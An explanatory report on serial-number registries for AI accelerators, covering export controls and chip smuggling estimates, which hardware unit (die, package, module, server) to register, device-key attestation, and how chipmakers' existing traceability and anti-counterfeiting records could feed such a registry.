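# Unique chip identities and serial-number registries for AI accelerators

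## What a chip registry is and why governments want one

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia. A chip registry is a list of individual accelerators. Each entry gives one chip's identity, owner, permitted location and status, such as in service, resold, scrapped or lost. A vehicle register similarly records each vehicle's number plate, keeper and address.

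Accelerators suit a registry because there are few of them and large organizations buy most of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by researchers from Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, estimated that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips made in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

A chipmaker's sales ledger records only the sale, while a registry has an entry for each chip that is updated after the sale. Suppose a chip company sells a cloud company abroad 1,000 servers of 8 accelerators each, plus 160 spare modules (a module is the removable board that carries one accelerator). The ledger may record this in two lines, one for the servers and one for the spares. The registry would have 1,000 × 8 + 160 = 8,160 entries. If the cloud company later resells 40 servers, 320 entries get a new owner.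 If a technician replaces a failed module with a spare, two entries change.

According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), the Singaporean company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had turned up "substantially" all of the rest, but not how many it had found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Either way, Nvidia knew what it had sold but still needed repeated visits to learn where the chips were. A registry would have given the auditors a list of which chips to expect at each address and required Megaspeed to report any move, though it would not have found the chips by itself.

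### Export controls and diversion

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China and certain other countries. The stated concern is that these chips, and the AI models trained on them, can improve weapons and surveillance systems (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023).

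The control mainly covers chips whose "total processing performance" reaches 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). This score is essentially the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the limit. A chip that scores only 1,600 is also covered if its score is high enough relative to its area.

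The rules on which chips can be sold, and to whom, keep changing. The US now allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Congress is close to barring sales of the newer Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. In November 2026 a new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. The rule exempts chips bound for companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them.

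Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user its export authorization does not allow. The structure of the chip trade makes this fairly easy. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Most of these chips are also made outside the United States, where US police cannot easily act. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) found signs that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. To counter diversion, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and overseas end-use checks. It carried out about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, covering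 all the goods it controls.

Chinese companies also rent accelerators in data centres outside China, and these chips never move. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and others, which was generally legal. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence where an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that sells such customers more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 H100s. A registry could help in such cases only if it recorded who uses the chips as well as who owns them and where they are.

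### How many chips have gone astray

Nobody knows how many controlled chips are smuggled into China, and the estimates have grown quickly. In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald guessed in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. In a 2025 CNAS report, they estimated about 140,000 for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk carried that figure forward to 2025, and the research group Epoch AI built its own model in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Because smuggled chips differ in performance, these studies also convert their totals into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

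| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The rows agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese black market from CNAS.

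Epoch AI estimated the total number of AI chips diverted to China in two ways. It first added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, reduced the count to allow for false or overstated allegations, and scaled the result up for cases that never came to light. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

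Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up the known cases to estimate all smuggling. The known cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Taken at face value, they imply 600,000 if half of all smuggling goes undetected and 3 million if nine-tenths does. Epoch AI's median assumption is that about a quarter is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Megaspeed and an indictment over servers made by the US company Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the known total. Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

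Customs data offer a rough, independent check on these estimates. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain by differences in record-keeping. It seems safe to conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but the evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate. A registry would narrow the range for registered chips, since inspectors could compare the chips they found with those that should be there. It would help little with accelerators sold before it began, unless their owners agreed to register them.

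### From the 2023 proposals to the 2026 debate

Researchers proposed chip registries twice in 2023, for different reasons. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted governments to be able to check that nobody was training large AI models in breach of agreed rules. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. They would need a complete list to draw a meaningful sample from, so Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory". Monitors would count chips at the factories able to make suitably advanced ones, of which there were then fewer than two dozen worldwide. Each holder would be responsible for the goods it held until the finished chip reached its final owner, and the directory would then link the chip's unique number to that owner. Owners would report resale and damage. Shavit argued that no single country could run this system, so a consortium of governments might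 have to, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its members.

Fist and Grunewald's CNAS working paper started from the problem that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. They recommended that BIS collect this information by adding a reporting condition to export licences, which it would normally grant, and that owners report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Random inspections would check the accuracy of the list. Fist and Grunewald estimated that the full programme would cost about $11 million a year.

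These two uses, enforcing export controls and verifying international agreements, have developed in parallel since. The 2024 report on computing power proposed an international registry. Every producer and seller would have to report each transfer, according to The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argued for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because a covert site may be hard to detect, several sites can share one training run, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed a looser system, with a body to which factories and suppliers would report production volumes and sales.

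A registry good enough for BIS's export controls may be inadequate for a treaty. An export registry serves one government, which wants to notice large losses and can tolerate small ones. Under a treaty, rival states must both trust the registry, and each will suspect the other of keeping chips off it. The cheater may also be a state with skilled engineers, so the chip identities have to withstand much stronger attacks.

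One objection to counting chips at all is that developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of AI performance, and may learn to spread a training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that distributed training is less efficient and so needs more hardware in total, which makes a registry covering most of the world's chips harder to evade. The yearly fall in operations needed is harder to answer, because a registry can follow only the largest users of computing power, and what counts as large will change.

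By 2026 the debate in Washington had turned largely to location. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Senator Tom Cotton quoted in a letter to the Commerce Department (2025), asked officials to explore location verification on advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills proposed for the annual defence bill (2026), would require it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates the questions of where a chip is, who has it, and what they use it for. A signal showing that a chip is in Johor is useful only to someone who knows where the chip should be, so *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested combining such signals with a central registry. The registry records each chip's expected location and owner, but it helps little in determining how the chip is used.

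### Identifiers, keys and signatures

An identifier is a number that names one chip. It does not by itself prove which chip is responding, because anyone who has seen the number can repeat it. To prove its identity, a chip must do something that only that chip can do, and cryptography provides a few ways to do this.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a quite different one. Engineers use hashes to check firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start and control it. If the hash of a chip's firmware matches the one the manufacturer published, the firmware is the manufacturer's version. This matters to a registry because firmware handles much of what a chip reports about itself.

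A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. It is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a practical amount of time. The owner uses the private key to produce a digital signature on a message *m*, usually by signing its hash: *s* = Sign(private key, hash(*m*)). Anyone with the public key can check that *s* matches *m*. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact message.

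Suppose an inspector wants to check one accelerator in the made-up consignment, and the chip holds its own private key, called its device key. The inspector sends the chip a random number that has never been used before. The chip signs the number, often together with a hash of its firmware, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key in the registry. Because the number is new each time, a recorded answer can't be reused. Engineers call this exchange attestation.

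Anybody can generate a key pair and claim it belongs to a chip, so the inspector also needs a certificate. This is a statement, signed by a body the inspector already trusts (a certificate authority), that a given public key belongs to a given genuine chip. A valid answer is strong evidence of identity but not a guarantee, because device keys can be extracted and identifiers altered. The signature also does not show who owns the chip or which building it is in. Those facts have to come from owners' reports, trade records, location checks and visits.

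### The tasks in order

The designer of a registry for the made-up consignment must first choose which unit to register. Registering servers would produce 1,000 entries and omit the 160 spare modules, while registering modules would produce 8,160 entries. Each unit then needs an identity. The chipmaker's existing serial numbers are the cheapest place to start, a device key proves a chip's identity, and tiny variations in the silicon can also identify it. Some authority has to certify these identities, withdraw the certificates of chips it no longer trusts, and issue new ones after repairs.

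An identifier that any program can read may let outsiders track a chip's user, so the designer must limit who can read it. The designer must also decide what each of the 8,160 entries contains, who may see the entries, and which body will hold and maintain the list as its custodian.

Then the custodian has to keep the list accurate. It compares the entries with factory output, sales and customs records, and has to explain any difference, such as 8,160 modules shipped but only 8,150 enrolled. Inspectors visit the cloud company's data centres and check the machines against the list. When chips are missing, the authorities must decide how to respond, which may include asking suppliers and service providers to refuse those chips, as mobile networks do with stolen phones.

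## Choosing between die, package, board and server as the registered unit

### How the hardware fits together

An accelerator begins as a die, a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A packaging company mounts one or more compute dies beside stacks of fast memory in a package, which is what most people mean by a GPU. The manufacturer then solders the package to a module, which adds power circuits and connectors. Modules plug into a baseboard, which goes into a server, and servers go into a rack.

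Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, has two compute dies and eight memory stacks in each package. A server usually holds eight B200 modules on one baseboard, as the servers in the made-up consignment do. Nvidia also sells Blackwell packages in a rack, the GB200 NVL72, where 18 trays each hold two boards, and each board carries two packages and a general-purpose processor (CPU). Fast links let all 72 packages work as one machine. AMD divides its silicon more finely, and its MI325X has eight compute dies on top of four dies that handle memory and communication.

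Nvidia named its NVL72 rack for the 72 GPU packages it holds. In March 2025 the company announced its next rack, which would also hold 72 packages, as the NVL144, counting dies instead. By January 2026 it had gone back to NVL72. If a rule required owners to report "each GPU" without defining the term, the reported count could be off by a factor of two.

| Unit | Identifier | How easily it comes out and sells | Entries for the consignment | What a list of these units alone would miss |
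|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Number inside the silicon | Almost never leaves its package | 16,320 | Which server holds it |
| Package | Mark on the surface, number readable by software | A specialist workshop can remount it | 8,160 | Which server holds it |
| Module | Serial number on a label and in software | A technician can remove it in minutes, and it sells second-hand | 8,160 | A package moved to another module |
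| Baseboard | Serial number | Comes out with or without its modules | 1,000 | Missing modules, spares |
| Server | Serial number on the case | Sells readily as a whole | 1,000 | Missing modules, spares |
| Rack | Serial number on the frame | Heavy, but its trays slide out | About 111, if the chips came in NVL72 racks | Missing trays and boards, spares |

The die count is 16,000 for the installed packages and 320 for the spares.

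### Packages or servers

Registering dies would double the number of entries and give an inspector almost no new information, because the two dies in a package travel together. Packages with more dies would need even more entries. If the consignment held MI325Xs, it would need 65,280 entries for the compute dies alone. A factory can use die numbers to explain how many good dies went into how many packages, so a registry could store them as details of the package.

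Each module in this consignment carries one package, so counting either gives the same total. But a repair workshop can move a package from a damaged module to another, as some in China do with gaming cards. The package should have the permanent registry entry because the computing power moves with it. The module's serial number is still worth recording because it's on a label that anyone can scan, whereas the package sits under a heat sink.

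Registering only servers takes the least work, because an inspector scans 1,000 labels and the trade paperwork often counts servers already. US licence applications for AI chips and servers must include the purchase order and state the total processing performance of the goods, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. A purchase order for this consignment would probably have one line for 1,000 servers and another for 160 modules.

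But suppose someone at the cloud company takes two modules out of each of 100 servers and sells them along with all 160 spares. Every registered server would still be in place, but 360 accelerators would be missing. A B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, so the missing chips would total roughly 13 million, more than the 12 million of remote computing power at which the November 2026 rule starts to require a licence.

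A server registry could also record how many accelerators each machine should contain. An inspector who opened one of the 100 servers and found six modules instead of eight would then know that two were missing. The count would not help if the seller had filled the empty slots with dead or weaker modules, and it would not cover the spares unless the storeroom had its own entry.

Servers also vary too much to be a good unit of computing power. One registry entry might represent eight accelerators in a B200 server, four in one tray of an NVL72, or 72 if the owner treats the whole rack as one computer.

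Registering packages takes more work because the cloud company has to read the identifiers and keep the list up to date. Storing the 8,160 rows is trivial for any database. Software on a running server can read all eight identifiers at once, so the company could list its installed chips without opening any cases. The spares take more effort because a module in a box has no power, so someone has to scan its label or plug it in.

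The extra work seems worth it for a consignment like this one. The package should be the registered unit, and each package's entry should name the server that holds it. Registering only servers makes sense mainly as a first step for machines sold before the registry began. Their owners could add the packages at the next maintenance visit.

### Links between entries, spares and repairs

A registry can connect the levels by recording each entry's parent, the larger object that contains it. A package's parent is a module, the module's parent is a server or a storeroom, and the server's parent is a site. Only the server or storeroom needs a recorded address, which everything inside it shares. If the cloud company moves a server to another building, it reports one change and the registry updates the location of the eight packages inside it. If it resells 40 servers, the buyer confirms 40 transfers,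 and the packages inside change owner with them.

Each link needs a start and end date, and the registry should keep old links. An investigator who finds a package in the wrong country can then look up the last server that held it and who owned that server at the time.

Repairs test this arrangement. For example, a technician may replace a failed module with a spare, and the cloud company may then send the failed module to the manufacturer, which supplies a different one.

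| Stage | Installed | In the storeroom | Away for repair | Held by the cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On delivery | 8,000 | 160 | 0 | 8,160 |
| After the swap | 8,000 | 159 | 1 | 8,160 |
| After the replacement arrives | 8,000 | 160 | 0 | 8,160 |

The cloud company ends with as many packages as it started with, but the registry now has 8,161 entries. The failed package still exists, and its entry moves to the manufacturer's name. If the manufacturer fits a new package to the old module, the package gets a new entry and the module keeps its serial number. A registry that tracked only module numbers would show no change.

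If 2 per cent of the installed modules failed each year, there would be 160 swaps a year, or about three a week, which a weekly report could cover. Technicians also move modules between slots to find out whether the module or the baseboard is at fault, so the link should name the server, not the slot, and the rules should allow a few days before a temporary move counts as a change. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, makes a similar allowance. It lets the Commerce Department require reports when a security check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but the department must allow reasonable time for verification or repair.

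Repairs can also hide diversion, because an owner can report a working module as dead and sell it. To make this harder, a failed package should stay in the registry under a named holder until the manufacturer confirms its return or an approved recycler confirms its destruction. Spares should be tracked the same way. If an operator reports 160 spare modules every year and never uses any, it has either had unusually few failures or is not counting the spares.

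Huizenga's text addresses repair and disposal in only one of its options, which lets a company headquartered in the US periodically certify that all its chips are accounted for instead of, for example, using location signals. To qualify, the company must keep secure control of the chips' operation and disposal, and of any repairs it carries out or directly supervises. This requirement doesn't cover repairs by anyone else, which are the most likely to break the chain of records.

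### Which accelerators to include

The simplest scope is the one exporters already apply. US regulations sort controlled goods into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers chips, and its main paragraph, 3A090.a, contains the limits of 4,800 and 1,600. The lower limit applies only at a performance density (the score divided by the area of the advanced logic dies in square millimetres) of 5.92 or more. Category 4A090 covers computers, boards and components that contain such chips. Some servers belong in other categories because of features such as encryption, so the October 2023 rule in the Federal Register added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine categories to identify items that contain a controlled chip. A server's status therefore depends on its chips and changes if they are removed.

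The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of 3A090, which adds up the scores of all the processing units on an integrated circuit, including those on separate dies, or chiplets, in one package. An MI325X scores about 20,900, so each of its eight compute dies would score about 2,600 alone, well under the 4,800 threshold, though each would still exceed the density limit. Ten dies scoring 1,500 each could fall below both limits if officials measured them separately, but in one package they would count as 15,000, about the same as an H100. The same text controls memory stacks sold on their own but not those that share a package with a processor. A registry that measures and lists whole packages would match the rule on both points.

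However, scores are added up only within a package, and chip designers have aimed just below the published limits. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China with slower links between chips to stay under the October 2022 limits. The October 2023 rule replaced those limits, and in January 2025 Nvidia named both chips among its products that met 3A090.a or 4A090.a, as TrendForce (2025) reported. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls begins, and its performance density was also just low enough to avoid that tier. Eight H20s in a server have a combined score of 18,944, which is higher than the score of a single H100.

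A registry that had copied the export limits would have missed the H800s sold before October 2023, which the government later decided were powerful enough to control. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds a higher limit by allowing case-by-case review of sales to China of chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, is just below the score limit. Independent laboratories test a sample from each batch, and the exporter must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. A registry should likewise record the exact version of each model, because one name may cover chips with different performance.

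Huizenga's text relies partly on officials' judgement to cover chips designed to avoid a limit. It defines a "covered integrated circuit product" as a chip, computer or other product in 3A090, 4A090 or the related .z categories, together with "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items. This would let officials add a chip like the H20 without writing a new formula, but would make it harder for manufacturers to know in advance what was covered. The definition excludes ordinary CPUs, network switch chips and anything not designed or marketed for data centres.

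The definition also leaves the choice of unit open. A B200 server contains eight covered chips and is itself a covered computer, so it could count as one product, eight or nine. A separate amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) defines a "covered integrated circuit" to include a computer. Huizenga's text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered products, but the department would have to decide what counts as one product.

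Congress could still settle this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Act in March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). In December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

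The data-centre condition is a harder compromise. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores about 5,300 and so falls under 3A090, but Huizenga's definition excludes it. Registering every such card would put home users on a government list, but registering none would miss companies that fill servers with them. The registry could include these cards only when a business buys them in large numbers, though a buyer could split its orders to avoid registration.

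For data-centre chips, the registry could start well below the licensing limit. BIS already requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise, for example with an approved packaging company's attestation that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption for chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorized. A transistor count is harder to design around than a performance score. The H20 has the same 80-billion-transistor die as the H100, with much of its performance switched off. But the RTX 4090 has about 76 billion transistors and some laptop processors have more than 30 billion, so the count works better as a first filter than as the rule for which chips to register.

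Coverage also depends on when chips are registered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes registering every chip above a threshold when it is made. Huizenga's text applies no requirements to chips inside the United States, so a registry built on it would have no entry for a chip bought there and smuggled out. Registration at the factory would close that gap. The manufacturer could register every data-centre package scoring 1,600 or more, whatever its density, while owners would have to report moves and resales only for models above the current export limit. When the limit next changed, the custodian would at least know which chips existed and who first bought them.

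## Starting from the serial numbers and records chipmakers already keep

Chipmakers number their products at almost every stage of manufacture, mainly to find out why some chips fail. A registry can start from these numbers. The records kept under them cover a chip's manufacture in detail but include almost nothing about its movements after the sale.

### One chip from wafer to server

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the dies in each B200 package in the made-up consignment, because Nvidia designs chips but has no chip factories. TSMC processes wafers in lots of up to 25, and a laser writes an identifier on each wafer. SEMI, the chip manufacturing industry's association, publishes standard formats for these marks, such as M12 for letters and digits and T7 for a two-dimensional barcode on the back. Machines read the mark at each step, which gives TSMC a history of every wafer.

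A die is first identified by its column and row on the wafer. Test equipment probes each die and records on a map which ones work. Around this stage, the chipmaker usually writes an electronic chip ID into the die by permanently blowing microscopic fuses. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a typical case, in which the company writes the lot, wafer and position into each chip during its first test. The engineering standard IEEE 1149.1-2013 set a general format for such IDs and a language for reading them, according to Electronic Products & Technology (2017).

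The ID is often the die's place of origin written in binary. U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up small computers, has code that builds a 64-bit ID from the fuses in Nvidia's Tegra chips, which are used in tablets and similar devices. The ID has 4 bits for the chip model, 4 for the vendor, 6 for the factory, 26 for the lot, 6 for the wafer and 9 each for the column and row. A lot code has five characters, each a digit or a letter, so there are 36⁵ = 60,466,176 possible codes, which just fit into 26 bits. The ID of a die from column 6, row 3 of wafer 14 would end in 001110 000000110 000000011. Two dies of the same model from one factory can share an ID only if the factory reuses a lot code.

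A packaging line then cuts up the wafer, sets aside the dies that failed, and mounts two good ones beside the memory. The package gets a mark on its surface. SEMI's *Specification for Device Marking* (2011, reapproved in 2023) covers marks with a unique code for each device. After a final test, another factory solders the package to its module and gives the module a serial number. Nvidia (2023) tells customers to find this number on a printed label with a barcode. They can also read it with Nvidia's software or, on many servers, through the management controller, a small separate computer that manages the hardware. Some servers have no such controller, and some controllers can't list GPU serial numbers.

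Nvidia's software also reports numbers that aren't printed on any label. The manual for its monitoring tool lists a "UUID" and a 64-bit per-device identifier, both unique to the GPU, and the serial number of the chassis that holds it. According to the manual, several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number. The GB200's boards carry two packages each, so a registry that listed them by serial number alone might count only half the accelerators.

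The table follows the package through these steps, with invented identifiers.

| Step | Who usually holds the record | Identifier | How an inspector could read it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Lot N7K42, wafer 14 | From TSMC's records |
| Wafer test | TSMC or a test contractor | Column 6, row 3 (first die); column 2, row 8 (second die) | From the fuses, with suitable software or test equipment |
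| Packaging | TSMC or a packaging contractor | Package P-20417 | On the package, under the heat sink |
| Module assembly | Nvidia and its contractor | Module M-5083 | On the label or in software |
| Server assembly | Server manufacturer | Server S-0112 | On the case and often in software |

### How the records join and where they break

Each company needs to record only which parts it put into which product. The server manufacturer records that server S-0112 contains module M-5083, the module factory records that M-5083 carries package P-20417, and the packaging company records that P-20417 holds the two dies. Someone with all three lists could trace a server in a data centre back to two positions on a wafer.

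SEMI's substrate-mapping standard, E142, gives factories a common format for recording which part sits at each position of a larger object. The same model covers wafers, multi-die packages and finished circuit boards, as Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*. Altium's *Thought Leader Article, Dave Huntley, PDF Solutions* describes manufacturers using such records to match each die's wafer test to its final test without any ID programmed into the die.

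Chipmakers usually keep these records to trace defects. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* points out that if a batch of packaged chips fails, the manufacturer can see whether they all came from the same wafer, or even the same part of it. A company that keeps records for this purpose has little reason to track chips that work.

Packaging contractors have been a weak point. Their profit margins are thin, and Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that many were reluctant to adopt E142. Huntley says in the article that contractors now lose business without it, though his company, PDF Solutions, sells systems for the standard. The article also describes a chip company that examined devices returned by customers and found that they had failed a test somewhere in the supply chain, but somebody had picked them up and sold them anyway.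 A registry should therefore collect the number of packages that failed and what happened to them, as well as the number that shipped.

Manufacturing records for accelerators are probably in good order, because the largest chip designers have run their own tracing systems for years. Tracing breaks down when chips change hands. Onto Innovation, which sells inspection equipment, notes that changes of ownership complicate record-keeping even within the manufacturing chain. Once chips leave that chain, a distributor's invoice may list only a model and a quantity, and a broker who buys used servers may record nothing a manufacturer could use.

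SEMI tried to close this gap. Its T23 standard set minimum requirements for device IDs and traceability in new designs. SEMI's *Smart and Efficient Supply Chain Integration* described a follow-up that would authenticate parts as they moved between companies. Huntley, who chairs the relevant task forces, later wrote that SEMI had decided to build consensus among companies and other standards bodies before continuing with the follow-up.

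### What the anti-counterfeiting programmes can prove

The industry has put more effort into stopping counterfeits than into following genuine chips. DARPA (2014), the Pentagon's research agency, linked more than one million suspect parts to known compromises of the defence supply chain over two years. Most counterfeits are old components, often from electronic waste, re-marked to look newer or better than they are, according to the World Semiconductor Council's *WSC Anti Counterfeiting White Paper* (2014).

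Diversion is a different problem from counterfeiting, because a smuggled B200 is usually genuine and would pass an authenticity test. Anti-counterfeiting programmes are useful to a registry mostly for their experience in getting competing companies to number parts, check them and report problems.

| Measure | Start | What a good result shows | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI T20 codes | 2009 | The code on the part is one the maker issued | Standard still current; little public sign of wide use |
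| SAE AS5553 | 2009 | The buyer followed a careful purchasing process | Common in defence and aerospace |
| US defence rules and GIDEP reports | 2012 | Nobody has reported this kind of part as suspect | Mandatory for many contractors |
| DNA marking | 2012 | The part passed through whoever applied the mark | One class of parts at one agency |
| SHIELD | 2014 | The tag in the package is genuine and shows no tampering | Prototypes |
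| SAE AS6171 | 2016 | A laboratory found no sign of a fake | Specialist test laboratories |

T20 replaces predictable serial numbers with codes that a forger can't easily guess, and anyone can ask an authentication service whether a code is valid. According to its text, this SEMI specification does not cover product tracing, although others could extend it to do so. SEMI's *Specification for Organization Identification by Digital Certificate* (2014) added certificates for companies, and its *Specification for Traceability by Self Authentication Service Body and Authentication Service Body* (2012) added a way to trace shipments. SEMI reapproved parts of T20 in 2022 and the tracing specification in 2024. Reapproval is only weak evidence of use, but it has some significance because SEMI's *Traceability NA TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2025) list 356 of the association's 1,098 standards as inactive.

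The engineering society SAE's standards address counterfeits from the buyer's side. AS5553 tells companies to buy from the original manufacturer or its authorized distributors where they can, to assess the risk when they can't, and to quarantine and report suspect parts. AS6171 sets out laboratory tests, from visual inspection and X-rays to electrical measurements, and matches the amount of testing to the risk. Chipmakers followed in 2016 with JESD243, their own standard for keeping counterfeits out of the supply chain (Maestas, *New Standard Supports Ongoing Efforts to Combat Counterfeit Semiconductors*, 2016). In 2024, the defence industry still lacked a common, tiered set of assurance standards, according to NDIA's *Clear Demand Signal Needed for CHIPS Success*.

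AS5553 spread largely because US law pushed contractors to buy parts carefully. Section 818 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2012 made contractors responsible for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts, and generally barred them from charging the government for replacements. They also had to report suspect parts within 60 days to GIDEP, a database shared by government agencies and their suppliers. A 2019 rule extended reporting to many civilian contracts. Yet the database received only about 500 reports of suspect counterfeits between fiscal years 2011 and 2015, most of them from contractors. Companies have a reason not to report, because doing so means admitting that a fake got into their stock. Owners who must report missing accelerators will be similarly reluctant.

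From late 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the US military, required suppliers of microcircuits to mark them with ink containing a unique sequence of plant DNA. About two years later the agency began marking the parts itself. The ink is hard to copy, but it can't show that a part was genuine before it was marked, or distinguish between chips in a batch marked with the same ink.

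DARPA's SHIELD programme was the most ambitious attempt to number every part. Its researchers designed a "dielet", a chip 0.1 millimetres on each side, which a manufacturer would put inside another chip's package. Each dielet would hold up to 100,000 transistors, with encryption, a radio link and sensors to detect tampering, and use less than 50 microwatts, according to DARPA (2015). DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes the aim as making counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable. An inspector would hold a reader near the part, and a server would check the dielet's response.

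DARPA wanted the dielet to cost one cent, so that makers of even cheap parts could afford it. Late in the programme, an official told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that it cost less than that, while existing security devices cost 25 cents or more. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* had reported hopes that commercial manufacturers would use the dielets too, but they don't appear to have reached ordinary products. The dielet's price was probably never the main obstacle. Packaging lines would have had to handle components the size of a dust speck, and buyers would have needed readers and a database, while much of the benefit would have gone to buyers rather than chipmakers.

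Per-chip security costs matter much less for accelerators than for cheap chips. Dielets for all 8,160 packages in the consignment would cost $81.60 at one cent each, or $2,040 at 25 cents each. The chipmaker Infineon calculated in 2020 that final programming and testing in secure rooms would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, so it wrote a secret key into each chip at the factory instead, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The same $3 increase would be trivial on an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

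### NIST and the links between companies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has recently started working on how to join different companies' records. It held a workshop on data standards in April 2024, summarized in its *CHIPS R&D Semiconductor Supply Chain Trust and Assurance Data Standards Workshop*. At another workshop a year later, chip companies including AMD, Intel and Qualcomm made traceability their top goal, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026).

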